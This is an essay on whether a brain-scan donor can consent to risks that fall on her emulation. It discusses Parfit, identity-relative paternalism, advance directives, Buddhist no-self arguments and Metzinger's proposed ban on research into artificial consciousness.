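Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans could produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". That duty doesn't depend on who they are, just as a hospital must treat an unconscious stranger before identifying him. Sandberg was less certain whether researchers could put such emulations into storage while they tried to make a better version. He noted in Gizmodo that some might have rights and yet have lives not worth experiencing, or be unable to express their wishes. Chomanski writes that several philosophers, including Thomas Metzinger, worry that engineers might cause enormous suffering by mistake and fail to notice it. Metzinger wants to ban research on artificial consciousness for this reason.

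In the passage that BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes, Sandberg adds that his incurable "patients" would require significant resources to care for while contributing nothing to better technology. A laboratory would then have a motive to delete them and to argue that Ana had agreed to it. But if they are not Ana, she had no right to agree to it.

Whether the altered emulation is Ana also matters if the laboratory wants to repair it. Using the original scan to restore Ana's memories and temper would be treatment if the emulation is Ana. If it is someone else, the laboratory would be replacing that person with Ana, which is closer to killing than curing. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, imagines doctors who copy a mentally ill patient's mind to a computer, delete the dysfunctional parts and copy the rest back. According to the post, many people think it would be rational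 to accept this treatment and that the patient would wake up cured. One commenter would count any mind that functions similarly enough to their own as themselves, and thinks this leaves room for some improvements. But "similarly enough" is as vague as the middle of Parfit's spectrum. An emulation that had grown attached to its new character also might not want the repair.

A laboratory may also discard imperfect emulations during model selection. Where a scan leaves gaps, modellers may have to build several versions, run them and keep the one that best matches the original brain. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, notes that the tests for a good match depend on assumptions in the philosophy of mind, especially if they are meant to show that a sense of self has survived. Whatever the tests, the laboratory will discard the candidates that seem least like the donor, and these are the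 ones the donor's consent is least likely to cover.

Selection can also increase total suffering while making each donor safer. Suppose a laboratory reruns each donor's scan until it gets a faithful emulation, and every run independently has the same odds as Ana's. For 100 donors, it would need about 143 runs. It would keep 100 faithful emulations, about 3 of them in severe distress, and discard about 43 altered ones, about 26 of them in severe distress. A donor who survives only as a faithful emulation would no longer have a 30% chance of dying, but the number of emulations in severe distress would rise from 20 to about 29.

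Sandberg suggests that destroying an emulation and restoring it from a backup might be only a partial death, in which it loses its memories since the last save. This might reassure a faithful emulation whose backup is almost exactly like it. It wouldn't reassure an altered emulation if the laboratory deletes it and starts again with a better model, because the replacement would be like Ana, not like the altered emulation.

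### Signing for a future patient with dementia

People already sign documents that may later govern the care of a very different mind. An advance directive sets out what medical treatment someone wants if they can no longer decide for themselves. They may sign it while healthy and later develop dementia, which can take away most of their memories and much of their character. If the person who signed no longer exists, the directive seems to be about someone else's care.

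In *Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem* (1988), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues for a low threshold of psychological continuity for remaining the same person, partly because contracts, promises and punishment would make little sense if moderate changes could end a person's existence. Brain damage severe enough to take a patient below that threshold has probably also destroyed the capacities that make someone a person. In that case, no new person has replaced the one who signed the directive, and the signer's wishes can still carry some authority, much as a will does after death.

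This answer works for dementia because dementia mainly removes abilities, but a bad scan can also replace them with something else. An altered emulation might be articulate and competent, yet remember a childhood that never happened and have a temper nothing like Ana's. If it fell below Buchanan's threshold, it would still be a person, and therefore a new one. Other emulations might be too damaged to be persons but still able to suffer. Ana's wishes about them might carry some weight, but a will cannot authorise anyone to hurt a creature that feels pain.

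Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, defended advance directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her found her remarkably happy, although she read her mystery novels at random and painted much the same picture every day. Dworkin supposes that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He distinguishes her experiential interests, such as enjoying her painting, from her critical interests in living the kind of life she thought worthwhile. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so he thinks respecting her autonomy means following her earlier view.

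Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should give more weight to the patient in front of them, who is enjoying her life. She also pointed out that people who sign directives may know little about what dementia will be like for them. Dworkin assumes that Margo is the same person as the woman who signed, but on a theory like Parfit's she might not be.

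Following Ana's form might keep an emulation in a life it hates, whereas following Margo's directive would end a life she enjoys. Dworkin's argument gives Ana's form some weight if pioneering brain emulation was one of her critical interests and the emulation is too confused to have any of its own. But that holds only if the emulation is Ana, because her critical interests concern only her own life. Dresser's argument applies whether or not the emulation is Ana, because it needs relief either way.

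The American philosopher David DeGrazia calls the difficulty "the someone else problem" and denies that dementia creates it. He argues that it comes from a mistaken psychological theory of what we are. If we are human animals, the animal that signed the directive is the same one that later lives in the nursing home. Dementia does disrupt what he calls narrative identity, the story through which people understand their own lives, and this may affect how much weight a directive deserves.

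DeGrazia's defence of the directive depends on a living body, which a destructive scan doesn't leave. On his theory, every emulation is someone other than the donor, including the 70 faithful ones. A laboratory that used dementia directives as a precedent for Ana's form therefore couldn't use one of the best defences of those directives.

### Emma and her thousands of donors

Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation named Emma, built by a fictional company called OpenMind. The company sets many of her parameters to the mean of thousands of volunteers' brains. At first she is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, her thinking resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and she needs about another million years to become coherent. The company also tests her by deceiving her, frightening her and erasing her memories.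 Could the volunteers' consent make these risks self-regarding?

No single volunteer could consent to the risks Emma bears, because none of them survives as Emma. A memory depends on a particular pattern of strong and weak connections, and averaging thousands of brains would blur those patterns, much as averaging thousands of portraits blurs the faces. Emma would probably not remember anyone's childhood, whereas the person in the middle of Parfit's spectrum has some of Parfit's memories and some of Garbo's.

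A patchwork of donors would preserve more than an average of them. Suppose *k* donors each supplied an equal share of an emulation's memories, intentions and traits, with no overlap. Each would have 1/*k* of the usual direct links to it. With two donors, both would just reach Parfit's threshold of half, but with three, none would. With 5,000, each would have 0.02% of the usual links.

The volunteers might instead claim that together they have become Emma. Parfit discusses a similar possibility, fusion, in which two people merge into one. Compatible traits can both survive, while opposed ones cancel out or weaken each other. He thinks people who are very similar might not regard this as death. But with thousands of donors, almost everything distinctive about each would disappear. As far as we know from the story, OpenMind's volunteers also go on living at home after their scans, so they have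 not merged into anything.

A group can sometimes agree to a risk because its members share it, as when business partners stake their firm's money. Emma's donors don't share her pain. Even if 5,000 of them sign, they waive only their own claims. Similarly, two parents supply all of a child's genes, but even if both agree to a risk to the child, they aren't risking their own lives.

Emma's own consent faces other obstacles besides the start-up problem. Informed consent requires that she know the truth, but OpenMind's tests depend on deceiving her. Her psychology also changes so drastically that her agreement at one stage would not guarantee her agreement at another. And Bradley and Saad think the process creates and destroys many distinct persons, so even if one Emma agreed, the others would not have.

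An emulation of Ana could also be partly an average. Modellers would have to fill in whatever her scan and recordings missed, and they might use typical values from other people's brains. Filling in a few values this way would probably make little difference. If they filled in nearly all of them, the result would be closer to Emma than to Ana, but there is no exact point at which Ana would stop taking the risk with her own life. Typical values might even make the emulation calmer than accurate ones would. The laboratory could then truthfully report fewer cases of distress while producing emulations that were less and less like Ana.

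## Refusing treatment at a later self's expense

People also become unlike their earlier selves without scanning errors. A man of sixty-five may have lost most of the memories, plans and opinions he had at fifteen, yet we usually say that if he damaged his lungs by smoking at fifteen, that was his own business. Parfit doubted this. If he was right, Ana's consent might not justify some risks to her emulation, even if the emulation is certainly Ana.

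### The boy who starts to smoke

Parfit rejects the assumption that a rational person cares equally about every part of their future. We rely on that assumption when we call a boy foolish for taking up smoking and hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Parfit imagines that he will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. He has far fewer direct psychological connections to the man who will suffer in forty years, and those connections are one of his two reasons for special concern about his future. So he thinks it can't be irrational to care less about the later pain. This discount depends on lost connections, not on time itself. He is almost as closely connected to himself next month as to himself tomorrow, so he has little reason to discount next month's pain.

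Parfit accepts the reply that every part of a person's future is equally theirs, but he thinks it is trivial. The birds outside his window share an ancestor with him, so they are literally his relatives, just as his children are, but that would not entitle them to an equal share of his estate.

If great imprudence is not always irrational, we need another way to criticise it, and Parfit proposes that it can be morally wrong. The boy regards himself at sixty-five much as he regards his friends' elderly parents. Future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", and they can't defend themselves because they don't exist yet. Parfit concludes that if it would be wrong to do something to another person, it is also wrong to do it to one's future self. One possible reason is that the boy increases total suffering, and the fact that he will be the one who suffers does not excuse this. Another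 is that people have special obligations to their future selves, as doctors have to their patients.

He then applies this to coercion, arguing that we have no general right to stop people from acting foolishly but may often stop them from doing something seriously wrong. In his view, autonomy does not include a right to impose great harm on oneself "for no good reason". He grants that two old objections to paternalism still apply: people learn from their own mistakes, and outsiders may be wrong about what counts as a mistake.

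### James, Jenny and John

Parfit did not say how these objections should be weighed against his argument in actual cases. Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, tries to do so for patients who refuse treatment. He describes three, all competent when they made their choices:

- James is in his late fifties and has several health problems. He refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he believes it contains a tracking microchip.
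- Jenny is about to give birth, and her baby is lying sideways. After taking part in an online forum, she refuses a caesarean and plans a home birth without any health professionals.
- John, a healthy man of fifty, collapses at a party. In his twenties, under the influence of a novel, he made decisions by rolling dice, and one result was a directive refusing resuscitation. He gave up the dice long ago but never looked at the directive again.

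Many doctors would try to change these patients' minds but would respect their decisions in the end. Wilkinson then changes the cases so that someone else decides for each patient. James now has an intellectual disability and cannot speak, and his mother refuses the vaccine because she believes it contains a microchip. Jenny lacks the capacity to decide, and a judge who reads the same kind of forum chooses the home birth for her. John's husband rolls a die and tells the other guests not to call an ambulance. Nobody thinks we should let these decisions stand, and Wilkinson asks whether the patients' own decisions are so different.

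The comparison is imperfect because the mother and the judge are deciding for someone they have a duty to protect. We might overrule them for failing in that duty rather than for harming another person. James has no such duty to himself, unless Parfit is right that we have special obligations to our future selves.

Wilkinson considers two principles. *Time-neutral paternalism* would prevent people from doing to themselves, now or later, what it would be wrong to do to others. It would overrule all three patients. *Identity-relative paternalism* applies only if the person choosing has weakened "prudential unity relations" with the person who will be harmed. These relations, mainly psychological connectedness and continuity, give us reason for special concern about our own future.

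James would probably fall ill soon, when he had hardly changed, so he may refuse under the second principle. John signed his directive decades ago and now has different interests and priorities. Jenny is harder to classify. She would face the consequences within days, but becoming a mother or losing the baby might change her values quickly. Wilkinson mentions a real woman whose baby died after an unassisted birth and who came to believe she had brainwashed herself with the internet.

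Wilkinson argues that harm can justify more interference when it is further away because the patient's own view of what is good for them then carries less weight, not because the moral reason to prevent harm grows with time. If the harm is near, strong self-interested reasons support the patient's view. If it will fall on a distant self, these reasons are weaker, and the moral reason may outweigh them. He draws here on Parfit's later work, in which strong impartial reasons can outweigh weak personal ones. For example, a passer-by has more reason to save a drowning child than to save an expensive suit.

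A further case leads Wilkinson to revise his principle. Abel will probably die without a liver transplant, and his brother Cain, the only suitable living donor in the family, refuses to donate. We may think Cain ought to help, but we would not cut him open against his will. Wilkinson therefore concludes that we should stop people from doing to a weakly connected future self whatever we would be *justified in stopping* them from doing to somebody else. This rules out a forced caesarean for Jenny. It might still allow a compulsory vaccine against a cancer that would develop decades later, if compulsory vaccines are justified when they protect other people.

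The final principle also allows doctors to decline a request for treatment that would harm a distant future self. This applies directly to Ana, because she is asking the laboratory to do something. The laboratory can protect a later self by saying no, without restraining Ana or touching her body, so it needs much less justification than a doctor who wants to operate on Jenny.

### One self or two

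Saunders, in *Paternalism, with and without identity*, poses a dilemma. If the present and future selves are different individuals, stopping the present self from harming the future one may be permissible, but it isn't paternalism. If they are the same individual, interfering is paternalism, but we can't justify it by saying the selves are distinct.

Saunders adds that Wilkinson may be able to avoid the objection by appealing to Parfit's view that identity need not be all or nothing. On that view, whether the two selves are one person may be an empty question. Wilkinson says that a follower of Parfit could either call the interference justified paternalism or deny that it is paternalism, and he thinks the two descriptions are equally plausible.

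*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, a later paper by van Oosterum that mostly sides with Wilkinson, defends the word "paternalism" on the ground that people can have several reasons for one act. A recovered alcoholic might stop her adult child from starting to drink, partly for the child's own good and partly to protect the very different person the child could be in fifty years. This may justify the label, but the second reason is still the ordinary one of protecting someone from another person's choice.

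Saunders's dilemma is more serious for a donor's consent than for the definition of paternalism. If the emulation is Ana, the laboratory can't dismiss her signature on the grounds that someone else bears the risk. But if it is another person, the laboratory can't treat her signature as consent to a risk she bears herself. Her consent can carry partial weight only on Parfit's intermediate view.

Van Oosterum questions the idea that Ana owns all her later selves and may do as she likes with them, since each decision comes from Ana at a particular moment. He thinks it is unfair to let one moment's preferences do lasting damage to all her later selves. But somebody has to choose now, and the later selves can't. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out, in a discussion of medical decisions for children, that it is hard to see how a self that does not yet exist could have a right to decide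 for an earlier one. So either Ana or outsiders must decide today, and van Oosterum's argument doesn't show that the outsiders will choose better. He concludes only that our reasons against interfering are weaker, though still present, when a choice harms a much-changed future self.

### A kidney and an oboe

Garstman, de Jong and Bernstein (2023), in *Does identity-relative paternalism prohibit (future) self-sacrifice?*, object that Wilkinson's principle would forbid generosity. In their example, Beth wants to donate a kidney, which would leave her future self with only one kidney and a somewhat higher risk of kidney failure. We would certainly stop Beth from taking somebody else's kidney, so under the principle we should apparently also stop her from giving away her future self's.

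The principle applies to kidney failure thirty years later, but not to the dangers of the operation itself, because Beth will hardly have changed by the time she has it. Parfit could reply that he objected only to great harm imposed for no good reason, and that saving a life is a good reason. But Wilkinson's wording has no such exception, and a good reason would not entitle Beth to take a stranger's kidney. If we think she may donate, we think she can accept sacrifices on her distant future self's behalf that she couldn't impose on a stranger.

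Beth's case matters if Ana volunteers to advance science, which is a better reason than curiosity. If Beth may accept a risk on behalf of the woman she will be in thirty years, Ana may be able to accept one on behalf of an emulation that is still partly her. This comparison doesn't justify the risk if the emulation is simply someone else.

Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, argues that the principle contradicts itself. In Schantz's example, an oboist has a condition that will destroy their hearing and dexterity and kill them within a year. A drug would slow the losses but bring death some months sooner. If the oboist takes it, they may later wish they had chosen more time with their family. If they refuse it, they may later wish they had kept their music. Either way, the later self who regrets the decision has different priorities from the self who made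 it, and has lost something important because of it. So the principle requires us to prevent the oboist from taking the drug and also from refusing it. Schantz thinks nearly every significant choice has this structure.

This argument makes the doubtful assumption that we would stop the oboist from doing either of these things to another person. If a guardian had to choose between the same two options for a patient, and both were reasonable, we would not be justified in preventing either choice. Wilkinson's principle would then let the oboist choose too.

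Schantz's other point, that we can't predict how a serious illness will change someone's values, is harder to answer. Wilkinson admits that there is no boundary between near and distant selves, and that we are often unsure how much a person will change. He replies that moral reasons often vary by degrees, and that even under Mill's principle we must weigh how much harm to others justifies interference. This is a good answer for a doctor deciding how hard to argue with a patient, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide whether a signature is valid.

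### Why we let people choose

In *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?*, Auckland (2023) observes that defenders of paternalism usually argue either that autonomy matters less than we think or that a particular choice was not really autonomous. Wilkinson instead argues that a competent choice has less authority over a distant self, so he does not need to find fault with how James, Jenny or John reasoned.

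Whether this is right depends on why we value choosing for ourselves. *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics* (White, 2020) adapts three reasons from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A choice has *instrumental* value because people usually know best what they want, as when they order a meal. It has *representative* value because it expresses something about them, as when someone picks a gift for their spouse. It has *symbolic* value because refusing to let an adult decide can be demeaning, even if others would decide better.

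White argues that the first two depend partly on psychological connectedness. If my tastes will be quite different in thirty years, I have no special insight into what I will want then, and I may come to reject the values that my choice expressed. This is true on every theory of identity. An animalist, for example, can be certain of being the same organism in old age and still judge poorly what they will enjoy. But a change of personality does not affect the symbolic value.

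The main weakness in Wilkinson's argument is that he treats the conflict between autonomy and welfare as one between self-interested and moral reasons. He gives the self-interested reasons less weight as connections to the later self fade, but if part of the value of choosing comes from a person's standing as an adult, that part does not fade. Ana could then object that the laboratory insults her when it overrules her for the sake of her distant future. Her objection assumes that she is deciding about her own life, because refusing to let her decide about another person's life would not demean her.

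Ana's choice also resembles Jenny's, because Ana can't know what it is like to be an emulation until she is one, and the experience may change her values. According to *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025), the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi holds that people have a right to make such transformative choices, and that others may interfere only when something outweighs that right. The paper disputes that this right exists. Even if it does, a one-in-five chance of severe distress could well outweigh it.

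### The next day or fifty years later

A laboratory could scan Ana's brain and start the emulation the next day, or it could preserve her brain and start the emulation fifty years later. It seems natural to compare the second emulation with the boy's later self, or with John at the party.

The comparison fails because nothing happens in Ana's mind during those fifty years, so she forms no new memories and loses no old ones. If the preservation did no damage, a faithful emulation has the same links to her whether it wakes the next day or fifty years later. Parfit's discount depends on those links, so it gives her no reason to care less about the emulation if it wakes later.

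A delay weakens connectedness only if someone lives through it:

| Schedule | Links between the Ana who signs and a faithful emulation | What else has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana signs, and the emulation starts the next day | Nearly all | Her medium, and perhaps her body |
| Ana signs, and the emulation starts after her brain has spent fifty years in storage | Nearly all when it wakes up | Also her friends, the law and the operator |
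| Ana signs, lives for fifty more years, and the laboratory then scans and runs her brain | Few, as with John | Her life has changed too, but she can sign again before the scan |
| The emulation starts the next day and lives for fifty years | Few by the end | It can agree or refuse for itself |

Storage does affect other relations. When she signed, Ana intended to go climbing with her friends the next summer. If her friends are dead and the laboratory has no body for her, she will never carry out many of her intentions, and grief may soon change her as losing a child might change Jenny. So an emulation may more quickly become unlike the Ana who signed if it wakes up after fifty years than if it wakes up the next day.

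Ana also knows much less about the conditions in which the emulation will wake up. She can inspect today's laboratory, but not the company that may own the hardware in fifty years. This makes her consent less informed, but it doesn't make the risk someone else's. Wilkinson suggests that advance directives might stop being binding after a certain time unless the patient has reviewed them, because people change their minds. A preserved brain can't change its mind or review a form, so if Ana's form should expire, the better reason is that the information she relied on is out of date.

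An emulation started after fifty years could even be more likely to resemble the woman who signed than one started the next day. If better modelling reduced the altered emulations from 30 in 100 to 5, and the rates of distress in each group stayed the same, about 3 of the 95 faithful emulations and 3 of the 5 altered ones would be in severe distress, a total of about 6 instead of 20.

With today's odds, Ana's weakest connections are to the altered emulations, and they are weak from the first second. Parfit gives no formula for how much less she may care about them. If, for illustration, the 18 distressed altered emulations each kept 40% of the usual links and she cared about their distress in proportion, she would treat her 20% risk as 2 + (18 × 0.4) = 9.2%. It might be rational for her to feel this way, but the emulations would suffer just as much, so the laboratory would be wrong to use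 the lower figure.

Wilkinson's principle has a consequence here that he calls a potential paradox. It may give us a reason to interfere if James would survive COVID-19 with brain damage, but not if he would die, because then no distant future James suffers. Likewise, the risk that Ana might live on in distress as somebody only loosely connected to her would give the laboratory a reason to refuse her, but the risk that she might die in the scan would not.

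Wilkinson also has to explain how a changed self can complain of a choice that made it who it is. If Jenny had gone to hospital, she would have become a different future self. He replies that the later Jenny is still physically and psychologically continuous with the woman who chose, so she can sensibly say that her life would have gone better if she had gone. A faithful emulation could make the same complaint after fifty years, at least on a psychological theory of identity. A badly altered emulation has no physical continuity with Ana and few psychological links to her, so the non-identity problem applies again.

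### Promises that a later self cannot undo

Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery counts against letting Ana order the laboratory to continue the run whatever the emulation later wants. But a case in Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* seems to support her. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in a few years and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks, because the man who asks will be only his "later self". In middle age he does ask. She may feel that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man she married.

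Parfit compares this way of talking to dividing a nation's history into periods. We can choose when to say that medieval England ended, but the division still reflects real changes. The wife's loyalty is understandable for similar reasons. But the bioethicist Dan Brock calls arrangements of this kind "tyranny of the present", because autonomy includes being able to revise one's plans. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, which cites him, finds no decisive objection to binding oneself in advance.

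Even if the nobleman may bind his later self, Ana can't use his argument, because he is giving away land, while she would be committing the emulation to pain. To explain why the laboratory should ignore the emulation's pleas, she would have to say that it is no longer really her. But in that case she had no authority to accept the pain on its behalf. Parfit himself finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves, just as they can't bind other people.

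### Ana's signature if Wilkinson is right, and if he is wrong

If Wilkinson is right, Ana's consent is strongest for a faithful emulation soon after it wakes up, whether that is tomorrow or in fifty years, and weakens as the emulation changes. Her consent alone would not justify a run of several decades. The laboratory could offer a short run and then ask the emulation whether to continue. It could also refuse to start at all if altered emulations would face a risk that it could not justify imposing on a stranger.

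If his critics are right, a competent adult keeps full authority over her own later life, however much she changes. Ana could then accept risks to the emulation in its fiftieth year as well as its first. But she would not have this authority over an altered emulation that is a different person.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about an emulation that is still Ana but has changed greatly. If it can speak, the laboratory can ask it, and neither side has a good reason to prefer the old form to its answer. The case is harder if the emulation has changed too much to answer and the form forbids anyone to pause the run or relieve its pain. A defender of Ana's authority could say that she had a stake in her own future and was entitled to settle it while she could. Wilkinson would treat her earlier wishes more like the views of a close relative, which doctors should normally follow but may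 override when following them would clearly harm the patient. His examples include a refusal of pain relief.

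## Donors who hold that there is no self

Suppose Ana reads Buddhist philosophy and concludes that no lasting self exists, only experiences and their causal connections. She returns to the laboratory and argues that its worry about harming someone else was confused. She says that 20 of her hundred runs may involve distress, but there is no stranger for it to happen to, so the laboratory can't wrong one.

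If Ana is right, nobody needs to find out whether the emulation is her. But philosophers deny the self in several ways, and many reach conclusions quite different from hers.

### Persons without selves

Buddhist philosophers distinguish conventional truth, which depends on our ordinary ways of talking, from ultimate truth, which concerns what exists regardless of how we talk. Siderits (2000), in *The Reality of Altruism*, explains that "person" is a convenient label for a causal series of bodily and mental events. It is conventionally true that an old man is the same person as the boy he once was, so we may hold him responsible for what the boy did. Ultimately, only the events exist. In a classical dialogue, the monk Nāgasena tells King Milinda that the king is neither the same person as the infant Milinda nor a different one. On Siderits's reading, this is because no statement about persons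 can be ultimately true. By the same reasoning, it is not ultimately true either that the emulation is Ana or that it is someone else.

Persons do exist conventionally, though. The philosopher Jay Garfield argues in the Barre Center for Buddhist Studies' *Losing Yourself* (2024) that we are "selfless persons". He told the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that we are more like roles than like actors.

Parfit's reductionism is similar. Siderits thinks that Parfit shares it with most schools of Abhidharma, the Buddhist tradition that analyses persons into momentary events. But a reductionist can still hold that psychological connections give us reason for special concern about some future people. As Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, points out, Parfit thought one could defend this position and also the bleaker one that we have no such reason. (*Anātman* is Sanskrit for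 "no self".)

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes the conscious self as a model that a system builds of itself. The system can't experience the model as a model, much as we look through a clean window without noticing the glass, so it seems to itself to be a real self with pains of its own. Metzinger calls this property transparency. Transparency doesn't depend on what the system believes, and he thinks simple animals with no beliefs about philosophy probably have it too.

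Someone can hold any of these views and still think that pain hurts and that it matters.

### Suffering without an owner

The eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva started from Ana's premise and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His *Bodhicaryāvatāra* describes the path of a bodhisattva, someone who seeks awakening to free all beings from suffering. In chapter 8 he considers a man who sees no need to prevent other people's suffering because it doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva answers that the suffering of the man's future body doesn't hurt him now either, yet the man guards against it.

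The central argument comes a few verses later, in 8.101–103:

1. A person is a series of mental and physical events, and a series is not a real thing in addition to its members.
2. So, ultimately, nobody owns any suffering.
3. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented, at least in their own case.
4. Since nobody owns it, the reason to prevent it can't be that it is mine. The reason must be that it is suffering.
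5. All suffering provides that reason equally.
6. So we should prevent either all suffering or none, including our own.
7. It would be absurd to prevent none.
8. So we should prevent suffering wherever it occurs.

For step 1, the translation in Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.101* compares a person to a line of ants or a marching army. Step 7 follows a reconstruction by Siderits that Harris quotes.

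Ana's claim that there is no stranger to suffer is a version of step 2. If the rest of the argument works, her claim gives the laboratory as much reason to prevent distress in the emulation as in Ana.

Scholars disagree about whether Śāntideva meant the verses this way. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that a later editor appears to have added the passages on ownerless suffering. Harris observes in *Altruism in the Charnel Ground* that the rest of the chapter consists of meditations, and he has suggested that these verses may also teach a meditation technique. But the argument is worth testing regardless of who wrote it or why.

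### Me and Archibald

Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism (not Bernard Williams, who wrote the torture cases), attacked Śāntideva's argument in his book *Altruism and Reality*. To be selfish, he says, I only need to tell myself apart from other people, and conventional truth lets me do that. So if Śāntideva denies only that persons are *ultimately* real, I can go on putting myself first. To rule that out, Śāntideva would have to deny that persons exist even conventionally. But then a bodhisattva couldn't tell who was in pain and wouldn't know whom to help. Paul Williams concludes that Śāntideva has destroyed the bodhisattva path.

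He thinks bodily continuity gives us a reason for special concern about our own future. For example, if I don't floss now, I will have painful gums later. On this view, Ana would lack that reason to worry about an emulation, because it is not bodily continuous with her.

Siderits replies that Śāntideva can accept conventional persons and ask what the convention is for. Small children do not care when a parent warns that they will be sorry tomorrow, and have to learn to regard tomorrow's pain as their own. We teach them this because it reduces suffering, since the present part of the series we call a person is usually well placed to look after the later parts. But sometimes we are just as well placed to relieve someone else's pain, and then we have the same reason to do so. Selfishness, on this account, is following the convention even when it no longer serves its purpose.

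Paul Williams also doubts that anyone can build persons out of impersonal events. My sneeze relieves me and startles you. Causal links run between people as well as within them, so we seem to need the idea of a person to know which links count. Siderits answers that we should group events so that the causal links within each group are as dense as possible. After the sneeze, my nose and my relief go on affecting each other, while your ear moves away with the rest of your body. This rule lets a person branch, and Siderits accepts that one series of events can continue into two others that have little to do with each other. He mentions that Tibetans are said to allow branching rebirth. A donor who goes home while an emulation runs across town would be an example of this.

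Another objection is that pain has to be *somebody's* pain. Siderits agrees that this is conventionally true and that every pain is felt. He denies only that the person who feels it is ultimately real. Other defenders avoid the metaphysics. Barbra Clayton, whom Harris cites, compares Śāntideva's reasoning to arguments against discrimination. On her reading, if I favour my own future welfare, I should be able to point to a relevant difference between it and other people's. Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, challenges the assumption that a conventional person must be a separate individual. Harris takes this to mean that other people's selves are part of one's own, but he finds no support for the idea in these verses.

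Harris thinks the argument fails even with Siderits's repairs. If the conventional link between me today and me tomorrow matters, I have a reason to put myself first, but if it doesn't matter because it is a fiction, I may have no reason to care about anyone's future, including my own. Śāntideva appeals to everyone's agreement that suffering should be prevented, but people may agree only because they think suffering happens to lasting persons. Harris imagines a world where suffering exists only in isolated mental flashes, and he has no intuitions about whether anyone ought to remove it.

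This is a serious problem for the claim that we should care about everyone equally, but the laboratory only needs to know whether an emulation's distress counts against the run at all. An emulation's experiences are connected over time, since it remembers the last minute of pain and dreads the next. Harris himself allows that if such connections matter, we have a moderate duty to relieve other people's suffering, though not a duty to be completely impartial.

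### No stranger, and no Ana either

Ana uses the no-self view to argue that nobody can object that the laboratory hurt them without asking, because there are no persons. But her permission also depends on there being persons, since her signature counts for more than a passer-by's only because she is supposed to bear the risk. Without an Ana, the signature is one event in a causal series, and it is hard to see how one event could authorise pain in another. Parfit likewise limited people's authority over their own futures when he argued that great imprudence can be morally wrong.

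The laboratory no longer has to answer a stranger's complaint, but it has also lost the consent that was supposed to justify the run. The distress is still a reason against the run, so the laboratory would have to show that going ahead is likely to do enough good. In that assessment, all 20 distressed runs count in full, including the 18 that are altered and might not have been Ana.

Ana might reply that pain doesn't matter either if it belongs to nobody. This is the apathetic side of Harris's dilemma, and it is consistent, but it gives her no reason to ask for an anaesthetic before the scan. If she wants one, she thinks some ownerless pain is worth preventing, and she has to explain why the emulation's pain isn't.

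The no-self view can also permit things that Ana would hate. If keeping one emulation in agony would prevent a great deal of suffering elsewhere, then under a theory that counts only suffering, the laboratory should continue, even if Ana and the emulation both begged it to stop. Most of us think a person may refuse to be sacrificed in this way, but that right is hard to defend if there are no persons.

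A no-self theorist has a reason to restore consent as a convention. Siderits thinks regarding ourselves as persons is useful because a system that can examine, control and revise its own conduct tends to do better. Consent could have a similar justification. A patient usually knows what she can bear, and has a strong motive to read the form carefully if she expects to feel the results. Hospitals therefore probably cause less misery if they ask for consent first.

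This justification is weak for a non-destructive scan, because Ana will go home and never feel what happens to the emulation. It is also weak for altered emulations, since what she knows about herself is a poor guide to what they can bear. An emulation that can examine and revise its own conduct is a person by the same convention, so its refusal should count for the same reason hers does.

Ana's argument also mixes conventional and ultimate truth. She can truly say "I consent" in the conventional sense, but in that sense the emulation may be another person, who hasn't consented. If there is ultimately nobody to wrong, there is also nobody to give consent. Harris accuses Śāntideva of similarly combining the ordinary intuition that suffering is bad with the ultimate truth that there are no selves.

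A society could adopt a new convention under which a faithful emulation counts as the same person as its donor. Siderits says that Buddhists already regard someone who dies and the one who is reborn as conventionally the same person. But if such conventions are meant to reduce suffering, it would be strange to choose one that let donors waive the objections of the emulations who suffer.

### Metzinger's ban

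Metzinger also thinks there are no selves of the kind we seem to be, but he wants much stricter rules than Ana does. He proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Research aimed at creating a conscious emulation would fall under the ban.

He argues that nobody should risk a dramatic and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to hardware other than brains, so nobody can calculate the risk. He thinks taking it is therefore unethical. During the ban, he argues, researchers should try to fill these gaps, and what they learn might justify ending the ban early or extending it.

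Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- States with a negative value, such as pain or a frustrated wish, become part of that model.
- The model is transparent, so the system can't distance itself from those states.

Metzinger doesn't claim that the four conditions together are enough for suffering, but he thinks we should treat anything that meets them as morally important. None of them requires a real self. He writes that self-models "do not have to be veridical" to cause suffering, so a system can be wrong about having a self and still suffer. A faithful emulation of Ana would meet all four conditions, because it would copy her self-model along with everything else.

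He also distinguishes risks that someone takes voluntarily from risks that fall on a system that might not accept them, such as a future conscious machine. Ana's signature would make the emulation's risks voluntary only if her acceptance counted as the emulation's.

Metzinger suggests that engineers might one day build conscious machines that cannot suffer. Such a machine might experience its self-model as only a model, or identify only with awareness and not with a body or a life story. This would not help Ana, because she feels her pains as her own, and an emulation that did not feel its pains that way would be an altered version of her.

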